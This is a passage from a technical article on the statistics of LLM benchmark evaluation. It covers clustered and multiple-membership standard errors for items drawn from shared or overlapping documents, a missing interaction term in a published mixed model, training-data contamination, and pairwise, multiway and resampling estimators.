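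For 15 tests the corrected threshold is 0.33%, and three of the five differences met it. The top model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, was 5.3 points ahead of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and 3.8 points ahead of Yi-6B. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 was 4.0 points ahead of its predecessor, v0.1. With the pooled standard error from the mixed model, the lead over Yi-6B narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.34%. The other 12 pairs remain undecided, so most of the ranking has little support.

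### The missing term

Mandujano Reyes says that the mixed model reproduces three of the standard errors in Miller's paper. This is correct for the standard error of a paired comparison and, if questions are equally correlated within every subject, for the clustered standard error of a single score. It is wrong for the clustered standard error of a comparison.

Miller obtains that standard error by applying the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores. It becomes larger if A's lead tends to be unusually big, or unusually small, on several questions from the same subject. The mixed model can't represent this pattern. Its equation is

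$$y_{im} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_d + b_i + e_{im},$$

where $d$ is now the subject. There is no interaction. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $u_d$. Two results on different questions from the same subject have covariance $\tau^2$, whether they belong to the same AI model or to two different ones. For two differences, the covariance is therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_{iA} - y_{iB},\; y_{jA} - y_{jB}) = \tau^2 - \tau^2 - \tau^2 + \tau^2 = 0.$$

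Under this statistical model, A's lead on one history question provides no information about its lead on the next. The paper derives only the covariance between two results of the same AI model, $\tau^2$, which is enough for a single score but not for a comparison.

The published numbers confirm this. The estimated variances are 0.0106 for subjects, 0.0572 for questions and 0.1265 for the remainder, and the standard error of 1.30 points is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1265/1497}$, which does not include the subject variance. An analysis that included questions but not subjects gave exactly the same test result for differences among the six AI models. Mandujano Reyes takes this agreement as a sign that the full model is correct, but it also means that grouping the questions by subject had no effect on the comparison. None of the three standard errors in the table allows for clustering of the differences.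 Mandujano Reyes recommends the mixed model over calculating a clustered standard error by hand, but anyone who follows this advice will report comparisons with no correction for clustering.

Adding $g_{md}$, a random effect for each combination of AI model and subject, fixes this. In the R package that Mandujano Reyes uses, the term is `(1 | model:category)`. The covariance above then becomes $2\sigma_g^2$. An effect for each combination of AI model and *item*, like the one in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, would not be enough, because it takes a new value for every item and so adds no covariance between a model's results on two items from the same subject.

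Educational testing, where a group of related questions is called a testlet, already has a term of the right form. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 AI models grade several student answers to each question. Their statistical model includes an effect for each AI model on each question. They wanted to find out which answers are hard to grade, and they fixed the strength of this effect in advance. A standard error for a comparison would require estimating the effect's variance.

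Even the repaired mixed model would not match Miller's formula exactly, because it has one interaction variance for all pairs of AI models, while the formula uses only the differences for the pair being compared. If the differences vary much more for some pairs than for others, the pooled variance will be too large for most pairs and too small for a few.

Whether the missing term matters for these six AI models depends on the target population, as it does for the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. A standard error of 1.30 points is about right for new questions from the same 14 subjects, but too small for a claim that extends to other subjects. The missing term usually matters for source documents, because few people care how an AI model does on the particular 40 texts in a benchmark.

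### How large the interaction is

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the correlation between differences directly. It used the results of the top ten models on an older MMLU-Pro leaderboard, with all 12,032 questions grouped into 14 subjects. The median correlation for the nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even this gives a design effect of 1.88.

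Pairs of models vary widely around the average. The AI models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart. Their gap came mostly from certain subjects, so the correlation between their differences was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5. The gap is about 15 standard errors if the questions are treated as independent, but 2.6 with the correction. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the benchmark is large enough to detect a true gap of that size 80% of the time, which requires about 2.8 standard errors. By this standard, four of the nine gaps were unresolved without the correction and six with it.

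The four pairs with the highest correlations between differences also had the least agreement between their item results (0.45 to 0.58, compared with 0.75 or more for the other pairs). This may be because closely related AI models share many of their interactions, which then also cancel in the difference.

These results depend on how the questions are grouped. When Kotawala assigned questions to 14 groups at random, the number of unresolved gaps went back to four, as it should. Grouping them by difficulty made all nine unresolved. This result is hard to interpret, because gaps between AI models are smaller on questions that nearly all of them answer correctly, and a new test could keep the same mix of difficulty. Fourteen is also a small number of groups for estimating a correlation.

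Kotawala's values allow a rough estimate of how the missing term could affect comparisons among the six AI models above, which answered about 107 questions per subject. With a correlation of 0.0067, the third highest of the nine, the design effect would be 1.7 and the standard error would rise from 1.30 to 1.70 points. Of the three differences that were significant after the correction for multiple tests, only the 5.3 points between first and last would remain significant. The estimate is rough because Kotawala's values come from different AI models and the subjects vary in size.

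Dependence within groups usually has a modest effect when there are many small groups. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares four AI models on their research proposals, using 200 sets of background literature that each yield six comparisons between proposals. Resampling whole sets rather than single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, and the four models kept the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

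### An AI model that trained on some of the documents

Training data can create a much larger interaction. Suppose A and B are equally good and would both score 75% on the benchmark of 40 documents, but A's training data included ten of the documents along with their questions. A scores 95% on those ten, which raises its overall score to 80%, so it appears to lead B by five points.

A's advantage is now 20 points on a quarter of the documents and zero on the rest, so its variance across documents is $0.2^2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.0075$. Adding this to the 0.006 from ordinary interactions more than doubles the covariance between differences from the same document. If the other variation stays about the same, the correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.065. A paired comparison that ignores documents gives a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the five-point lead is significant. Accounting for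 documents raises the standard error to about 2.9 points, and the lead is no longer significant.

The wider interval is still centred on a five-point lead. It reflects how much that lead might vary if the evaluation were repeated with 40 new documents, about a quarter of which A had seen. If the ranking is meant to apply to documents that neither AI model has seen, the true difference is zero and the five points are bias, which no standard error can correct. Adding more documents would make the interval more misleading if A had seen the same share of them, because it would narrow around the wrong value.

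An analyst who knows which documents A trained on can leave them out, or add a fixed effect for having seen a document and exclude that effect when comparing the AI models. Identifying those documents from the results alone is difficult. With ten items per document, the noise in the difference on any one document is about 14 points, so a gain of 20 points does not stand out. Hidden test data avoid the problem. In July 2026, NIST launched an evaluation programme whose datasets developers cannot access, for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

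If every AI model has trained on the same documents and gained equally, the gain is part of $u_d$ and cancels when models are compared. All the scores are too high, but the differences between them are unaffected, except near 100%, where scores have little room to rise. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve language models on medical questions, provides some evidence for this pattern. The models tended to answer correctly the questions they could reconstruct. But on the same question, a model that could reconstruct it was hardly more likely to get it right than one that could not (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no association). This fits an advantage shared by all twelve models, although it would also fit if well-known questions were easier.

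## Items drawn from several documents

The design effect and the clustered standard error both assume that each item comes from one document. Many benchmarks violate this assumption by design, because they test whether an AI model can combine information from several documents.

For HotpotQA, crowd workers wrote questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. A question might ask when a certain composer's university was founded, which requires the article about the composer and the one about the university. MuSiQue links two to four simple questions into a chain, where each step after the first depends on an earlier answer. Each of the 824 questions in FRAMES requires two to 15 Wikipedia articles. Several questions can use the same article. For example, the article about the university could also be used in a question about another graduate.

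Benchmarks can overlap too. Many of MMLU-Pro's questions come from the older MMLU, and the rest come from other sources, including the benchmarks TheoremQA and SciBench. Some leaderboards average the scores from several benchmarks, so each benchmark's score is a single observation. On such a leaderboard, the MMLU-Pro score belongs partly to MMLU and partly to the other sources, and it is not independent of the MMLU score if the leaderboard includes both.

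### Nested, crossed and multiple-membership data

*Multiple membership multiple classification (MMMC) models* (Browne, Goldstein and Rasbash, 2001) describes how observations belong to groups in terms of classifications, which are rules that assign observations to groups of one kind. A single-membership classification assigns each observation to one group, and a multiple-membership classification assigns it to a set of groups.

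| Structure | In schools | In benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | Pupils belong to classes, and each class to one school | Items come from documents, and each document from one website |
| Crossed | Each pupil has one primary school and one secondary school | Each MGSM item has one maths problem and one language |
| Multiple membership | A pupil attends two secondary schools | An item draws on two documents |

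Crossed data have two kinds of group, neither nested within the other. In multiple-membership data, an item can belong to several groups of the same kind.

Treating "first document" and "second document" as separate classifications would turn the last case into the crossed one, but the article about the university would then have two unrelated effects, one for when it came first in a question and one for when it came second. Durrant, Vassallo and Smith (2018), in *Assessment of Multiple Membership Multilevel Models*, object to a similar step in survey research, where some households keep the same interviewer from one round of a survey to the next and others get a new one. A crossed model gives the same interviewer one effect as the previous interviewer and an unrelated effect as the current one.

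### How chaining breaks ordinary clusters

Three items are enough to show the problem. Item A uses documents 1 and 2, item B uses documents 2 and 3, and item C uses only document 3. A and B are correlated because they share document 2, and B and C are correlated because they share document 3, but A and C share no documents.

Ordinary clusters can't represent this. The clustered formula treats items in different clusters as independent, so A has to be in the same cluster as B, and B in the same cluster as C. That puts A and C together too. This is called chaining, where items with no shared source end up in one cluster because other items connect them.

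In a real benchmark, chaining soon connects almost all the documents. Suppose there are 1,000 documents and each question draws on two of them, chosen at random. By a standard result on random networks, one dominant cluster begins to form once there are more than about 500 questions. With 2,000 questions, each document appears in four questions on average, and the dominant cluster contains about 98% of the documents. The clustered standard error is then close to useless, since it is zero when there is a single cluster.

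An analyst can avoid chaining in two easy ways, but both ignore real dependence. The first is to assign each item to its main document. If B's main document is 2, then B and C count as independent although they share document 3. The second is to treat each combination of documents as its own cluster. A, B and C each have a different combination, so they all count as independent and the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

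### The multiple-membership term

A multiple-membership model lets an item belong to each of its documents in part. Take a single AI model again, so that $u_d$ is everything that makes it do better or worse on document $d$. Its result on item $i$ is

$$y_i = \mu + \sum_d w_{id}\,u_d + e_i, \qquad \sum_d w_{id} = 1.$$

The membership weight $w_{id}$ is the share of item $i$ assigned to document $d$, and it is zero for documents that the item doesn't use. The analyst chooses the weights before fitting the model. Leckie (2019), in *Multiple membership multilevel models*, gives the example of a student who has two lessons a week with one teacher and three with another, which suggests weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If an item needs two facts from one document and one from another, the weights could be 2/3 and 1/3. If every item has only one document, all weights are 0 or 1 and the equation is the same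 as for ordinary clusters.

The sum is a weighted average of document effects, and multiplying an effect by $w$ multiplies its variance by $w^2$. If the document effects are independent and each has variance $\sigma_u^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_d w_{id}\,u_d\Big) = \sigma_u^2 \sum_d w_{id}^2.$$

For the covariance of items $i$ and $j$, multiply their two sums together. Every product of two different documents has an expected value of zero, so only the documents that both items use contribute:

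$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, y_j) = \sigma_u^2 \sum_d w_{id}\,w_{jd}.$$

With equal weights, A's source part is $0.5u_1 + 0.5u_2$, B's is $0.5u_2 + 0.5u_3$, and C's is $u_3$. The variance of A's source part is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ in units of $\sigma_u^2$. Document 2 has a weight of 0.5 in both A and B, so their covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The table shows all the values, with variances on the diagonal.

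| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A and C are uncorrelated, as they should be, and each is still correlated with B. B has a higher covariance with C than with A because C depends entirely on the document it shares with B. The benchmark as a whole also no longer has a single intraclass correlation, since the correlation between two items depends on which documents they share and with what weights.

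### The source variance of a benchmark score

A benchmark score averages over all $n$ items. Write the source part of that average and collect the terms that belong to each document:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_d w_{id}\,u_d = \sum_d c_d\,u_d, \qquad c_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{id}.$$

Here $c_d$ is the average weight of document $d$ over all items, or its share of the whole benchmark. These shares add up to one. Taking the variance in the same way, and adding the item-level noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$, gives

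$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \sigma_u^2 \sum_d c_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

For A, B and C, the shares of documents 1, 2 and 3 are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and their squares sum to 0.39. Summing all nine numbers in the table and dividing by $3^2$ gives the same result. Treating the items as independent would count only the diagonal and give 0.22, while treating all three as if they came from one document would give 1.

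Adding questions reduces the noise term, but it doesn't reduce $\sum_d c_d^2$ if the new questions draw on the same documents in the same proportions. This sum is smallest, at $1/D$, when all $D$ documents have equal shares. Its inverse can be read as an effective number of documents. Only adding documents or using the existing ones more evenly can increase that number.

The earlier benchmark had 400 questions and 40 documents, and an AI model scored 75% on it. Suppose each question now draws equally on two documents, and the variance between documents is still 0.0375. Each document appears in 20 questions and is listed first in ten of them. Its share of the score is $20 \times 0.5/400 = 1/40$, the same as when every question had one document. Combining documents in pairs therefore does not change the source variance of the score, but it makes ordinary clusters unreliable.

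| Treatment of the 400 questions | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All independent | 2.2 points |
| Clustered by the document listed first | about 2.6 points |
| Overlapping questions merged into one cluster | 0 |
| Multiple membership | 3.7 points |

Clustering by the first document misses most of the dependence. The 20 questions that use a given document form 380 ordered pairs, but only 90 of those pairs are in the same cluster. With ten times as many questions on the same documents, the correct standard error would fall only from 3.7 to 3.1 points.

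The standard error is larger when one document is a source for many of the questions. If one of the 40 documents is a source for half of the questions, its share of the total weight is 0.25. If the other documents share the remaining weight equally, the effective number of documents falls from 40 to 13, and the standard error rises to 5.8 points. An analyst can calculate the effective number of documents before testing any AI model, because it depends only on the list of sources for each question.

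In a comparison of two AI models, only the model-by-source interactions remain of this variance, as with one document per item. If each interaction has variance $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ is now each model's own noise, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B) = 2\sigma_g^2 \sum_d c_d^2 + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

With the earlier interaction variance of 0.003, the popular document raises the lower limit on the standard error from 1.2 to 2.1 points.

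### Pupils who change schools

The method comes from research on schools, where researchers usually left out pupils who changed schools during a study. Hill and Goldstein (1998), in *Multilevel modeling of educational data with cross-classification and missing identification for units*, criticised this practice, which could exclude most pupils and bias the results. They proposed giving each pupil a weight for each school, such as the proportion of time spent there, and derived the variance formula with squared weights.

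Browne and colleagues combined multiple membership with nested and crossed groups in a single framework. In one of their examples, on salmonella in Danish poultry, each flock of chickens came from a mixture of parent flocks. The records showed the exact mixture, so the weights were known. The flocks were also nested within houses on farms. In another example, each region of Scotland is a member of all its neighbouring regions. A multiple-membership term can also describe an AI model with several ancestors.

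Hill and Goldstein were mainly interested in a different problem, in which each unit belongs to a single group but the group is unknown. In their data on the English skills of Australian primary pupils, 460 of 4,539 pupils had no recorded class for 1992, though each had belonged to only one. A benchmark has the same problem when an item came from one of three possible documents and nobody knows which.

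For a pupil with three possible classes, Hill and Goldstein used weights of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.577, instead of 1/3. The squares of these weights add up to one, so the pupil keeps the full class variance $\sigma_u^2$, which is right for someone who belonged to a single class. But these weights exaggerate the covariances between pupils. If two pupils have the same three possible classes, each equally likely, the chance that they were in the same class is one in three, so their covariance should be $\sigma_u^2/3$. With weights of $1/\sqrt{3}$, both pupils have the same weighted sum of class effects, so their covariance is the full $\sigma_u^2$, as if they had certainly been classmates.

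Weights of 1/3 give the right covariance, $3 \times (1/3)^2 = 1/3$, but too little variance for each pupil. The missing variance matters less for a benchmark score, because a benchmark has far more pairs of items than items, and the missing variance can be included in the item-level noise. Using the probabilities themselves as weights is therefore safer when an item's source is uncertain, and Leckie also describes the method this way.

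### What wrong memberships do to the estimates

So far we have assumed that the source variance $\sigma_u^2$ is known. In practice, analysts estimate it from the results, and a wrong list of memberships distorts the estimate.

The most common mistake is to assign every observation to a single group. Chung (2009), in *The impact of ignoring multiple-membership data structures*, simulated pupils who attend several schools and fitted an ordinary nested model to the data. The model underestimated the variance between schools and overestimated the variance between pupils.

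The covariance formula gives the approximate size of the error. Suppose a share $f$ of the pupils divide their time equally between two schools, but the analyst assigns each of them to only one. A pupil's true weight on the assigned school is then $1 - f/2$ on average. Two pupils assigned to the same school have an average covariance of about $(1 - f/2)^2\sigma_u^2$, which the analyst mistakes for $\sigma_u^2$.

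| Share with two groups | Estimated group variance, as a share of the true one |
|---|---|
| 8% | 92% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 100% | 25% |

The first row is realistic for schools. *The Impact of Sample Size in Cross-Classified Multiple Membership Multilevel Models* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes an English study from 2009 in which 8% of pupils changed secondary school. The nested model in that study did give a smaller variance between schools than the full model, although it also ignored the pupils' neighbourhoods. The last row applies to a benchmark like HotpotQA, where every question has two sources. Showing that the mistake is harmless in schools would therefore be weak evidence that it is harmless on such benchmarks.

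Using a multiple-membership model with the wrong weights can also cause problems. Durrant and colleagues tested this on simulated survey data with a yes-or-no outcome, like the result on a benchmark item. Their typical dataset had 5,760 households and 240 interviewers, and some households had a different interviewer in the second round. They chose the true weights of the two interviewers, generated 1,000 datasets for each scenario, and analysed every dataset with nine sets of weights, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9.

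With the correct weights, the estimated variance between interviewers was off by less than 4% on average, and more than 90% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. With badly wrong weights, the average error could exceed 60%, and in the worst cases fewer than 5% of the intervals contained the true value. The errors were largest when many households had two interviewers. Halving the number of households had no noticeable effect on the errors.

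The reason is again the covariance. If the true weights are equal, two households that share one interviewer have a covariance of $0.25\sigma_u^2$. An analyst who gives that interviewer a weight of 0.9 expects $0.81\sigma_u^2$. The statistical model can fit the weaker correlation in the data only by estimating a smaller $\sigma_u^2$.

With wrong weights, the regression coefficients were off by at most 3%. On a benchmark, the score would be about right, but its standard error could be far too small or too large.

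Durrant and colleagues recommend trying several sets of weights and keeping the one with the best deviance information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. This method often failed to pick the exact weights, but the average error in the variance stayed below 10%. When they applied it to a British survey of families in which 68% of households had changed interviewer, the best-fitting model gave the current interviewer a weight of 0.9. The differences in fit were modest, so this is weak evidence that the current interviewer matters more.

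Durrant and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Wolff Smith and Beretvas (2014), in which the choice of weights made little difference in a small simulation with continuous outcomes. Durrant and colleagues themselves found that any reasonable weights worked when few households had two interviewers. Neither result is reassuring for a benchmark where every item has several sources.

Correct weights don't help much if there are too few groups. Chung and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets under each of 243 combinations of conditions, with pupils who could belong to several schools and several neighbourhoods. There were 20, 50 or 100 schools, and 20, 50 or 100 neighbourhoods. Estimates of the group variances were substantially biased when there were relatively few groups, but estimates of the regression coefficients and the variance between pupils were not. A benchmark with 20 documents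 may therefore give a poor estimate of $\sigma_u^2$ even if every source is recorded perfectly.

The formulas also assume that the documents in an item are unrelated. This is doubtful for a question that combines two linked Wikipedia articles, since an AI model that does well on questions about one probably does well on questions about the other. Slides from the MLDS Center, Maryland's education data centre, show the calculation for two schools. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.5 between the school effects, the variance is $0.25 + 0.25 + 2 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ instead of 0.5. In the accompanying simulation, the estimated variance between schools was inaccurate mainly when half of the pupils changed schools, the correlation was 0.5 and schools explained little of the variation. Its standard error was biased whenever the correlation was high. If the related documents fall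 into recognisable topics, a random effect for topic would account for part of this correlation.

### Questions that need every document

When the weights sum to one, an item's source effect is a weighted average of its documents' effects. With $k$ equally weighted documents, its variance is $\sigma_u^2/k$, so a question based on 15 articles has much less source variance than a question based on two. Tranmer, Steel and Browne (2014), in *Multiple-membership multiple-classification models for social network and group dependences*, consider this sensible for pupils in networks of friends, because each group should matter less to someone who belongs to many. It is harder to defend for a question that an AI model can answer only if it understands every document, because such a question is at least as hard as its hardest document.

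Averaging can greatly understate the variance. For example, an AI model might handle 80% of documents perfectly and misread the other 20%. On questions about one document, it is right 80% of the time, and the variance between documents is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. On questions that need two documents, it is right only if it handles both, which has a probability of 0.64. The variance is then $0.64 \times 0.36 = 0.23$, whereas averaging gives 0.08.

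Averaging also underestimates the correlation between questions. If two such questions share one document, they involve three documents, and the model gets both right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$. Subtracting $0.64^2$ gives a covariance of 0.10.

| Rule for a question with two documents | Weight of each | Variance of one question | Covariance of two questions that share a document |
|---|---|---|---|
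| Average ($1/k$) | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Square root ($1/\sqrt{k}$) | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Sum (1) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Actual values if both documents are necessary | | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The square-root rule gives every item the same source variance, however many documents it draws on, while the sum rule gives a variance that grows with each added document. The actual values here lie between the values from these two rules, and averaging gives values that are too low.

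The most accurate rule depends on the AI model. In this example, misreading one document lowers the chance of a right answer by the probability that the model reads all the others correctly. For a model that reads 95% of documents correctly, that is 0.95 for a question with two documents and 0.81 for one with five, so the sum rule is fairly accurate. For a model that reads only half correctly, it is 0.5 for a question with two documents, the same weight that averaging would assign. Averaging is therefore less suitable for better AI models when a question requires every document. If either of two documents is enough to answer a question, averaging instead overstates the covariance. The model with an 80% success rate would then fail only when it misread both, and the covariance would be 0.006, well below the 0.04 that averaging predicts.

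Changing the rule makes no difference if every item has the same number of equally weighted documents. Doubling all the weights makes the estimated $\sigma_u^2$ a quarter as large and leaves the documents' contribution to the standard error unchanged. The choice of rule therefore hardly matters for HotpotQA, where every question has two sources, though it still matters whether the two weights are equal, as the simulations with interviewers showed. The rule does matter for FRAMES, because averaging would give a question with two articles 7.5 times the source variance of one with 15.

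Tranmer and colleagues tried all three rules on the grades of 968 American school students, using groups of friends as the overlapping groups. The estimated variance between schools hardly changed, and the variance between individual students changed slightly. This is only mild support for treating the rules as interchangeable, because groups of friends explained just a few per cent of the variation in grades. Changing their weights could therefore have little effect on the other estimates.

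Their study also shows that a variance component can overstate a source's share of the variation when items have several sources. The component for pairs of friends was 0.139, on a scale where the total variance is about 1. But many students belonged to several pairs, which reduces each pair's contribution, and some belonged to none. Multiplying the component by the average sum of squared weights, 0.42, gives 0.058, so pairs of friends accounted for about 6% of the variation rather than 14%. A benchmark analyst who reports the share of variation due to documents needs to make the same adjustment.

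For questions that need every document, the simplest alternative to averaging is to fit the statistical model with each of the three rules and compare the fit and standard errors. If the standard errors are similar, the choice of rule is unimportant. Including the number of documents as a fixed effect also helps, because questions that need more documents are usually harder. In the example above, accuracy falls from 80% to 64% when a second document is necessary, and document effects with a mean of zero cannot produce that drop, however they are weighted.

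A random effect for each combination of documents can represent difficulty that arises only when two particular documents are combined. Estimating this effect requires several questions about the same combination, but many benchmarks have only one. The most direct approach is to model the chance of handling each document and multiply these chances. This matches how such questions work, but the model is no longer a weighted sum. The formula with $c_d$ therefore does not apply, and the analyst has to find the standard error by simulation.

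## Handling overlap without random effects

A multiple-membership model needs membership weights, a rule for combining documents and an assumed distribution of document effects. Methods without random effects need only a list of which items share a document. They are enough to estimate how precise a score or a lead is if the benchmark has many documents.

### Adding up the pairs that share a document

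Miller's clustered formula adds up products of residuals, the differences $r_i = y_i - \bar{y}$ between each result and the average, for items in the same cluster. The same idea works without clusters. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, developed it for data on pairs of countries, where a change of leadership in one country can affect its relations with all the others. Their estimator includes the product for any two observations that have a country in common. For a benchmark score, it becomes

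$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}\,r_i\,r_j,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if items $i$ and $j$ share at least one document or are the same item, and 0 otherwise. A pair that shares two documents still counts once.

In the earlier three-item example, A uses documents 1 and 2, B uses 2 and 3, and C uses only 3. If an AI model gets A and B right and C wrong, its average score is 2/3, so the residuals are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3.

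| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/9 | 1/9 | left out |
| B | 1/9 | 1/9 | −2/9 |
| C | left out | −2/9 | 4/9 |

The seven products add up to 4/9. Dividing by $3^2$ gives a variance of 0.049 and a standard error of 0.22. When chaining puts all three items in one cluster, A and C also count as a pair, which brings the total to exactly zero.

The formula has no weights. Each product estimates the covariance of two items, whether the documents' effects average, add up or combine in some other way. The estimator therefore also works when a question needs every document, a case that a weighted average describes poorly. To compare two AI models, the analyst applies the estimator to the differences between their scores, as with Miller's formula.

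Aronow and colleagues reanalysed a study of military disputes, with 39,988 yearly observations on 1,178 pairs drawn from 146 states. The standard error for the effect of an alliance was 0.069 when all observations were treated as independent and 0.175 when each pair of states was its own cluster. It rose to 0.265 when the calculation allowed for correlation between any observations with a state in common. Clustering by pair, which is like treating each combination of documents as a separate cluster, therefore missed much of the dependence. The study's finding that membership of the same international organisations reduces conflict was no longer significant.

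*Inference with Arbitrary Clustering* (Colella, Lalive and colleagues, 2019) extended the estimator to any pattern of links, including partial links with $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The paper tested whether invented policies, which tended to reach neighbouring counties together, appeared to affect earnings in 3,141 US counties. None of the policies had any effect, so a test at the 5% level should find an effect 5% of the time. It found one 9.1% of the time with no correction, 6.8% with clusters by state and 5.5% with the pairwise estimator.

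The list of links has to be roughly right. In another test, with larger groups of neighbours, the false-positive rate was 5.9% when the estimator linked counties within the correct distance. It was 10.5% at a third of that distance and 9.1% at about three times that distance, compared with 11.9% with no correction. Linking too many items is therefore not a safe default. The estimator also ignores indirect links, so if two questions use different but related documents, their product stays out of the sum and the standard error will probably be too small.

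### Multiway clustering

Most statistical software offers a simpler method, multiway clustering, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011) describe in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*. It suits crossed data such as MGSM. The analyst calculates the clustered variance by maths problem, by language and by the combination of the two, then adds the first two variances and subtracts the third, because items that share both a problem and a language would otherwise count twice.

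Each item must have exactly one group per dimension. For HotpotQA, an analyst might try "first document" and "second document" as the two dimensions. If item A lists documents 1 and 2 in that order and item B lists 2 and 3, document 2 is second in A but first in B, so the method treats A and B as unrelated. Listing B's documents as 3 and 2 solves this, unless another item, D, uses documents 1 and 3. Both are already first documents, 1 in A and 3 in B, so D would need two first documents, and no ordering works for all three items.

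Both multiway clustering and the pairwise estimator can produce a negative variance. If the AI model gets only B right, the residuals of A, B and C are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and the seven products add up to −2/9. Ordinary clusters cannot produce a negative variance, because the products within each cluster add up to a square. Cameron and colleagues write that, in their experience, negative variances are infrequent and occur mainly when there are very few groups and no real need to cluster in more than one dimension. They suggest using the largest one-way standard error instead.

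### Resampling documents that overlap

When every item has one document, an analyst can also estimate the standard error by resampling. The analyst draws as many documents as the benchmark has, with replacement, and averages the results on all their items. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of these averages is the estimate of the standard error.

When items use overlapping sets of documents, a random draw of documents does not settle which items to include in the sample. Suppose we draw three times from documents 1, 2 and 3 and get 1, 1 and 3. Item A uses document 1, which was drawn twice, and document 2, which was not drawn. Should A be in the sample twice, once or not at all?

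One possible rule is to add the counts of an item's documents, so A appears twice and B and C once each. Another is to multiply the counts, which drops any item with a missing document and leaves only C. If the AI model gets A and B right and C wrong, its score in this draw is 75% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

The choice also matters in a large benchmark. In the earlier example, 400 questions each draw on two of 40 documents. If no two questions use the same pair, the correct standard error is 3.7 points.

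| Rule for an item with two documents | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|
| Add the counts | 2.1 points |
| Multiply the counts | 4.6 points |
| Correct value | 3.7 points |

Adding the counts gives about the same standard error as treating all 400 questions as independent. When a draw leaves out a document, its questions keep half their weight through their other document, so the resampling captures only a quarter of each covariance. Multiplying the counts captures nearly all of the covariance, but it counts the variance from individual questions about three times because each question's weight varies so much.

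For crossed data, Cameron and colleagues suggest resampling separately by each of the two dimensions and by their combination, then adding the first two variances and subtracting the third, as before. This again requires each observation to belong to only one group in each dimension. For overlapping documents, the pairwise estimator is simpler and doesn't require choosing a rule.

### When shared documents need no correction

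Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to cluster depends on whether researchers sampled whole groups and whether they assigned a treatment by group. By this argument, neither correlation within groups nor a change in the standard error is a sufficient reason to correct for shared documents. If someone draws people at random from a whole country to estimate average income, the ordinary standard error is correct even though people in the same region have similar incomes.

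For an earlier draft, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of ten million people in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the others, so its average effect was zero. They repeatedly sampled 1% of the people, and in practice every sample included people from all 100 groups. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals always contained the true effect, so they were much too wide. If the 100 groups had been a random sample from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been the right one. The data would look the same in both cases, so choosing between the two standard errors requires outside knowledge of how the groups were selected.

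Benchmarks are simpler than most of the studies that Abadie and colleagues have in mind. When every AI model answers every item, there is no treatment to assign by group, and only the sampling of documents matters. (If different AI models answered questions about different documents, assignment would matter too.)

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer questions about its 40 product manuals, and its benchmark has ten questions on each. As in the earlier example with one document per question, the variance is 0.0375 between manuals and 0.15 within them. The manuals are the whole population of interest, so only the variance within them contributes to the standard error, which is $\sqrt{0.15/400}$, or 1.9 points.

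Now suppose that the company has 80 manuals and chose 40 of them at random. For such cases, Abadie and colleagues take a weighted average of two variances, the clustered variance and the one that applies when the data include every group. The second variance's weight is the share of all groups that are in the sample, which is one half here.

| Population that the score should describe | Standard error |
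|---|---|
| Questions about these 40 manuals | 1.9 points |
| Questions about 80 manuals, including these 40 | 2.9 points |
| Questions about an unlimited supply of similar manuals | 3.6 points |

The usual clustered formula is meant to estimate the quantity in the last row in every case. If the questions combine several manuals and the analyst cares only about these 40 manuals, the analyst can leave out every product of two different items, which reduces the pairwise estimator to the ordinary standard error.

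This assumes that the questions are a random sample of the possible questions about each manual. If an employee wrote all ten questions from the same two pages, the pages are also a sample of groups, so by the same rule the analyst should cluster by page.

The rule is harder to apply to public benchmarks, because their builders rarely select documents at random from a defined population. A clustered standard error then describes how much an estimate would vary if the benchmark were rebuilt with similar documents, which is still what most leaderboard readers need to know. Builders who do sample from a defined population have more options. Klosin and Roth (2026), in *Simple Standard Errors for Complicated (Quasi-)Experimental Designs*, derive standard errors that allow for complicated dependence in the sampling itself. Applying them to a benchmark would require knowing the probability of selecting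 each item and each pair of items.

### Too few documents

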